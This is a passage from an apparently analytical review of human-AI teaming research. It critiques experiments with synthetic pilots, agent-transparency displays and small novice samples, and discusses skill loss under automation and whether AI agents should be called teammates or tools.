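| Synthetic | 293 | 608 | 820 | 14.9 |
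| Inexperienced person | 249 | 765 | 866 | 19.3 |
| Experimenter | 398 | 854 | 939 | 25.5 |

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot handled targets less efficiently than crews of three novices but did as well overall. The journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), repeats this conclusion. But finding no significant difference between two groups of ten does not show that they were equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in crew scores, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from 22 points worse with the synthetic pilot to 111 points better.

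The comparison also favours the software. In four of its 50 missions, technical faults stopped the synthetic pilot from interacting with its crew. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for studying how the pilot coordinates when it works, but a real crew would have had to cope with the failures. Participants also received templates for writing messages the software could understand.

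The synthetic pilot had averaged 889 in 120 earlier test runs with simple simulated crewmates, higher than any group of pilots in the table, but it scored only 608 with people. The tests with simulated partners had therefore greatly overestimated how well it would perform with people, much as testing an agent trained by self-play with a copy of itself does.

Good crews tend to "push" information, sending it before anyone asks, while weaker crews have to "pull" it by asking. Cooke and colleagues report that crews with the synthetic pilot did more pulling than pushing. The figures only partly support this, because these crews sent the fewest updates and repeated requests most often but also asked the fewest questions about each other's status. The clearest difference is that crews with human pilots asked fewer of these questions as the session went on, presumably because they learned what their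 colleagues needed, whereas crews with the synthetic pilot showed no such change.

Crews that included the experimenter did best on nearly every measure, although their other two members were as new to the task as those in the other crews. They also had much better odds of successfully handling surprises such as a new target. A single partner who passes on information at the right time can therefore improve a whole crew, which is encouraging for agent designers. However, the experimenter also flew better than the novices, so timing was not the only advantage.

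### Shared mental models

Team researchers often attribute good coordination to shared mental models. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes these as common knowledge that lets team members anticipate each other's needs and actions. An operator model helps the agent anticipate the operator but does not help the operator anticipate the agent.

The report's committee expects people and AI together to do better than either alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. These conditions are sensible, but they are the committee's judgement rather than the result of an experiment that varied all four. The committee also says that current AI falls substantially short of what an effective teammate needs, and that changing military tasks make such teams hard to evaluate.

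People's impressions of a team are a poor substitute for measuring its performance. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compared all-human, all-AI and mixed teams in a simulated emergency and found that how much members felt they shared an understanding did not predict how well the team performed.

Unexpected events seem to be especially hard for mixed teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, reports that teams with synthetic members score lower on coordinated awareness and struggle to reorganise when something new happens. Much of this evidence comes from studies of remotely piloted aircraft and uses a measure that Cooke's group helped to develop, so it is probably not independent of the experiments above. In a later study with a synthetic pilot, Lematta introduced failures over ten missions and found that high-performing crews interacted in more varied ways. A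 crew that tries different ways of working may be more likely to find one that works after a failure, but it would also be harder for an agent to predict.

### Showing operators what the agent is doing

Displaying what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next can help an operator predict it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on such displays, published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Most found some benefit, and only two found that the extra information increased workload. The clearest improvement was that people more often accepted the agent's good proposals and rejected its bad ones. Measuring this is more useful than measuring how often controllers agreed with advice, as MAHALO did, where explanation had no overall effect on agreement.

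Skraaning and Jamieson ran the most relevant experiments, using licensed nuclear operators. When displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. When an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities, these benefits disappeared, and operators noticed fewer deviations and checked the system less often. They may have been watching the agent instead of the plant, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

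An agent that manages a whole process may therefore need a different kind of display from one that operates a valve. Van de Merwe and colleagues also suggest building the information into existing displays. None of the 17 experiments tested Johnson and colleagues' three requirements for joint work (observability, predictability and directability) together.

### Who took part, and what researchers measured

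Most of this evidence comes from people who don't do the work for a living. Twelve of the 17 transparency experiments used non-experts. Four used experts, but two of those counted car drivers as experts. Cooke's crews were university students. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested four levels of autonomy with 41 people, 34 of whom had less than five hours' experience with drones.

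Studying novices instead of experts can change a result as well as make it less certain. Novices have more to gain from an AI's help and are less likely to notice its mistakes. Judging by the 2024 meta-analysis, replacing students with professionals could turn a team that does worse than the better partner alone into one that does better than either partner alone, simply because the person would then outperform the AI.

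Samples are often small too. The transparency experiments had between 10 and 176 participants. A study with ten crews of each type has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, twice the average benefit of AI to people in the 2024 review. Exclusions also matter more in a small sample. Rebensky and colleagues removed six people with unusual trust scores, although trust was one of the things they were studying, so the remaining participants probably look more alike than the original group.

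Researchers also use the same words for different measurements. For example, they measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, in several ways. One common method is to pause the simulation and ask factual questions, and another is to have people rate their own awareness. In a transparency experiment that used both, scores improved on the questions but not on the ratings. Cooke and colleagues instead counted how many surprises a crew dealt with. A review that combines such results under one heading may be comparing knowledge, confidence and teamwork.

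Some experiments replace the agent with a person. In an earlier study, Cooke and colleagues told half the crews that their human pilot was synthetic. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions than the other crews did, and in later missions they gave more praise and reported less workload. Such experiments show how expectations affect people, but they could not reveal the misunderstandings and breakdowns that occurred with the real software.

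### The ironies of automation

These experiments are too short to show what happens to an operator who monitors an agent for years. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These include taking over when the automation fails, which takes more skill than routine operation.

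Operators maintain that skill through practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new level smoothly with as few actions as possible, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. Diagnosing the fault also requires knowledge of the plant, and an operator who rarely uses that knowledge may be slow to recall it.

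Monitoring also makes it harder to keep track of the current situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. After an alarm, an operator who has only been watching a process may have to work out what state it is in and what has just changed, which an operator who had been controlling it would already know. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a related dilemma, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

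Giving the agent less authority can improve the team's performance. Rebensky and colleagues cite research on controlling several drones in which performance improved more when the agent asked for consent before acting than under manual control or full autonomy. The operator had less to do but still had to follow events. In a busy sector, however, a controller might start approving requests without checking them.

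### When captured behaviour goes out of date

The same changes affect any model of the operator. Suppose a controller resolves 20 conflicts per shift, and a developer needs 500 examples to train a model. Collecting them takes 25 shifts. If an agent then handles nine conflicts in ten, collecting another 500 takes 250 shifts. The new examples will also be unrepresentative, because they will mostly be conflicts the agent could not solve.

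Her technique may change as well. In the earlier example, she aims for 7 miles of separation because the result scatters around her target by 0.8 miles. If lack of practice increased the scatter to 1.2 miles, the same reasoning would give

5 + 2.5 × 1.2 = 8

A model trained on the old recordings would still predict 7, while one trained on the new recordings would predict her behaviour correctly. But using the second model to advise colleagues would mean recommending her larger margin, which results from lost practice, to people who could safely use a smaller one.

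An operator may also adapt to the agent itself. Suppose the agent predicts that she will turn an aircraft five minutes before the crossing, and warns her if she hasn't. Once she knows the warning is dependable, she may start waiting for it. The agent's warnings would then have made its prediction wrong, although it was right when she worked alone.

Researchers have measured parts of this process. Players in Carroll's *Overcooked* study learned to work around rigid agents within a session, and participants in the weather study changed about half of their choices that differed from the model's advice. Bainbridge's comparison of experienced and inexperienced process operators is also based on observation. The claim that years of working beside an agent would make controllers' recordings worse as training data is a plausible inference. Short experiments cannot show how fast this would happen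 or how much accuracy a model would lose.

Regular simulator sessions without the agent would let controllers practise and would give developers fresh recordings. Comparing these with recordings of normal work would also show how far each controller had adapted. But the sessions would take time from already busy controllers, who might behave differently when they know the traffic is not real.

### Teammate or tool

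Researchers disagree about whether to call AI agents teammates. *Human-AI Teaming* quotes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who asks whether users who are promised a perfect teammate will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, describe his view that more automation need not mean less human control, and that a designer can provide a high level of both.

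The National Academies committee replies that, unlike a map or a helmet, an agent with its own part in a changing task has to coordinate with its user. Thinking of the agent as a teammate directs designers' attention to that coordination, including when to offer help and how to take over from each other. The committee rejects the idea that teammates must be equals, and compares agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which can belong to a team without having human abilities or authority.

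Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, reserves "teaming" for close, interdependent collaboration with an element of social bonding. Few control-room agents would meet that definition. Operators may not see agents as teammates either. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to regard AI as a subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful than working with another person.

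The committee's argument is convincing as advice to designers, because an agent that shares control has to coordinate with operators, no matter what people call it. Shneiderman's warning applies more to how a manufacturer describes the agent to operators. If calling the agent a "teammate" leads a controller to expect help it cannot give, she may stop checking for herself.

Both sides want people to stay in charge. Gao and colleagues describe AI agents as teammates but say that even the most advanced should not have final decision-making authority. Rebensky and colleagues expect responsibility for mistakes in military operations to rest largely with the operator. But formal authority does not guarantee control. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies says that to have control, a person needs freedom to choose, enough time, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to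 influence the system and predict what it will do. A controller who has five seconds to veto a turn in traffic she has not been following meets few of these conditions.

Suppose an agent normally warns a controller about a third aircraft while she deals with two others, and one day it fails to. If the agent is a tool under her supervision, she should have kept looking, and the manufacturer may be responsible for a defect. If it is a teammate with an assigned duty, she had more reason to rely on it, and the employer who assigned that duty shares the responsibility. But the employer's share should not depend on whether the agent is called a tool or a teammate. If managers gave her more traffic because they expected the agent to warn her, they relied on it too.
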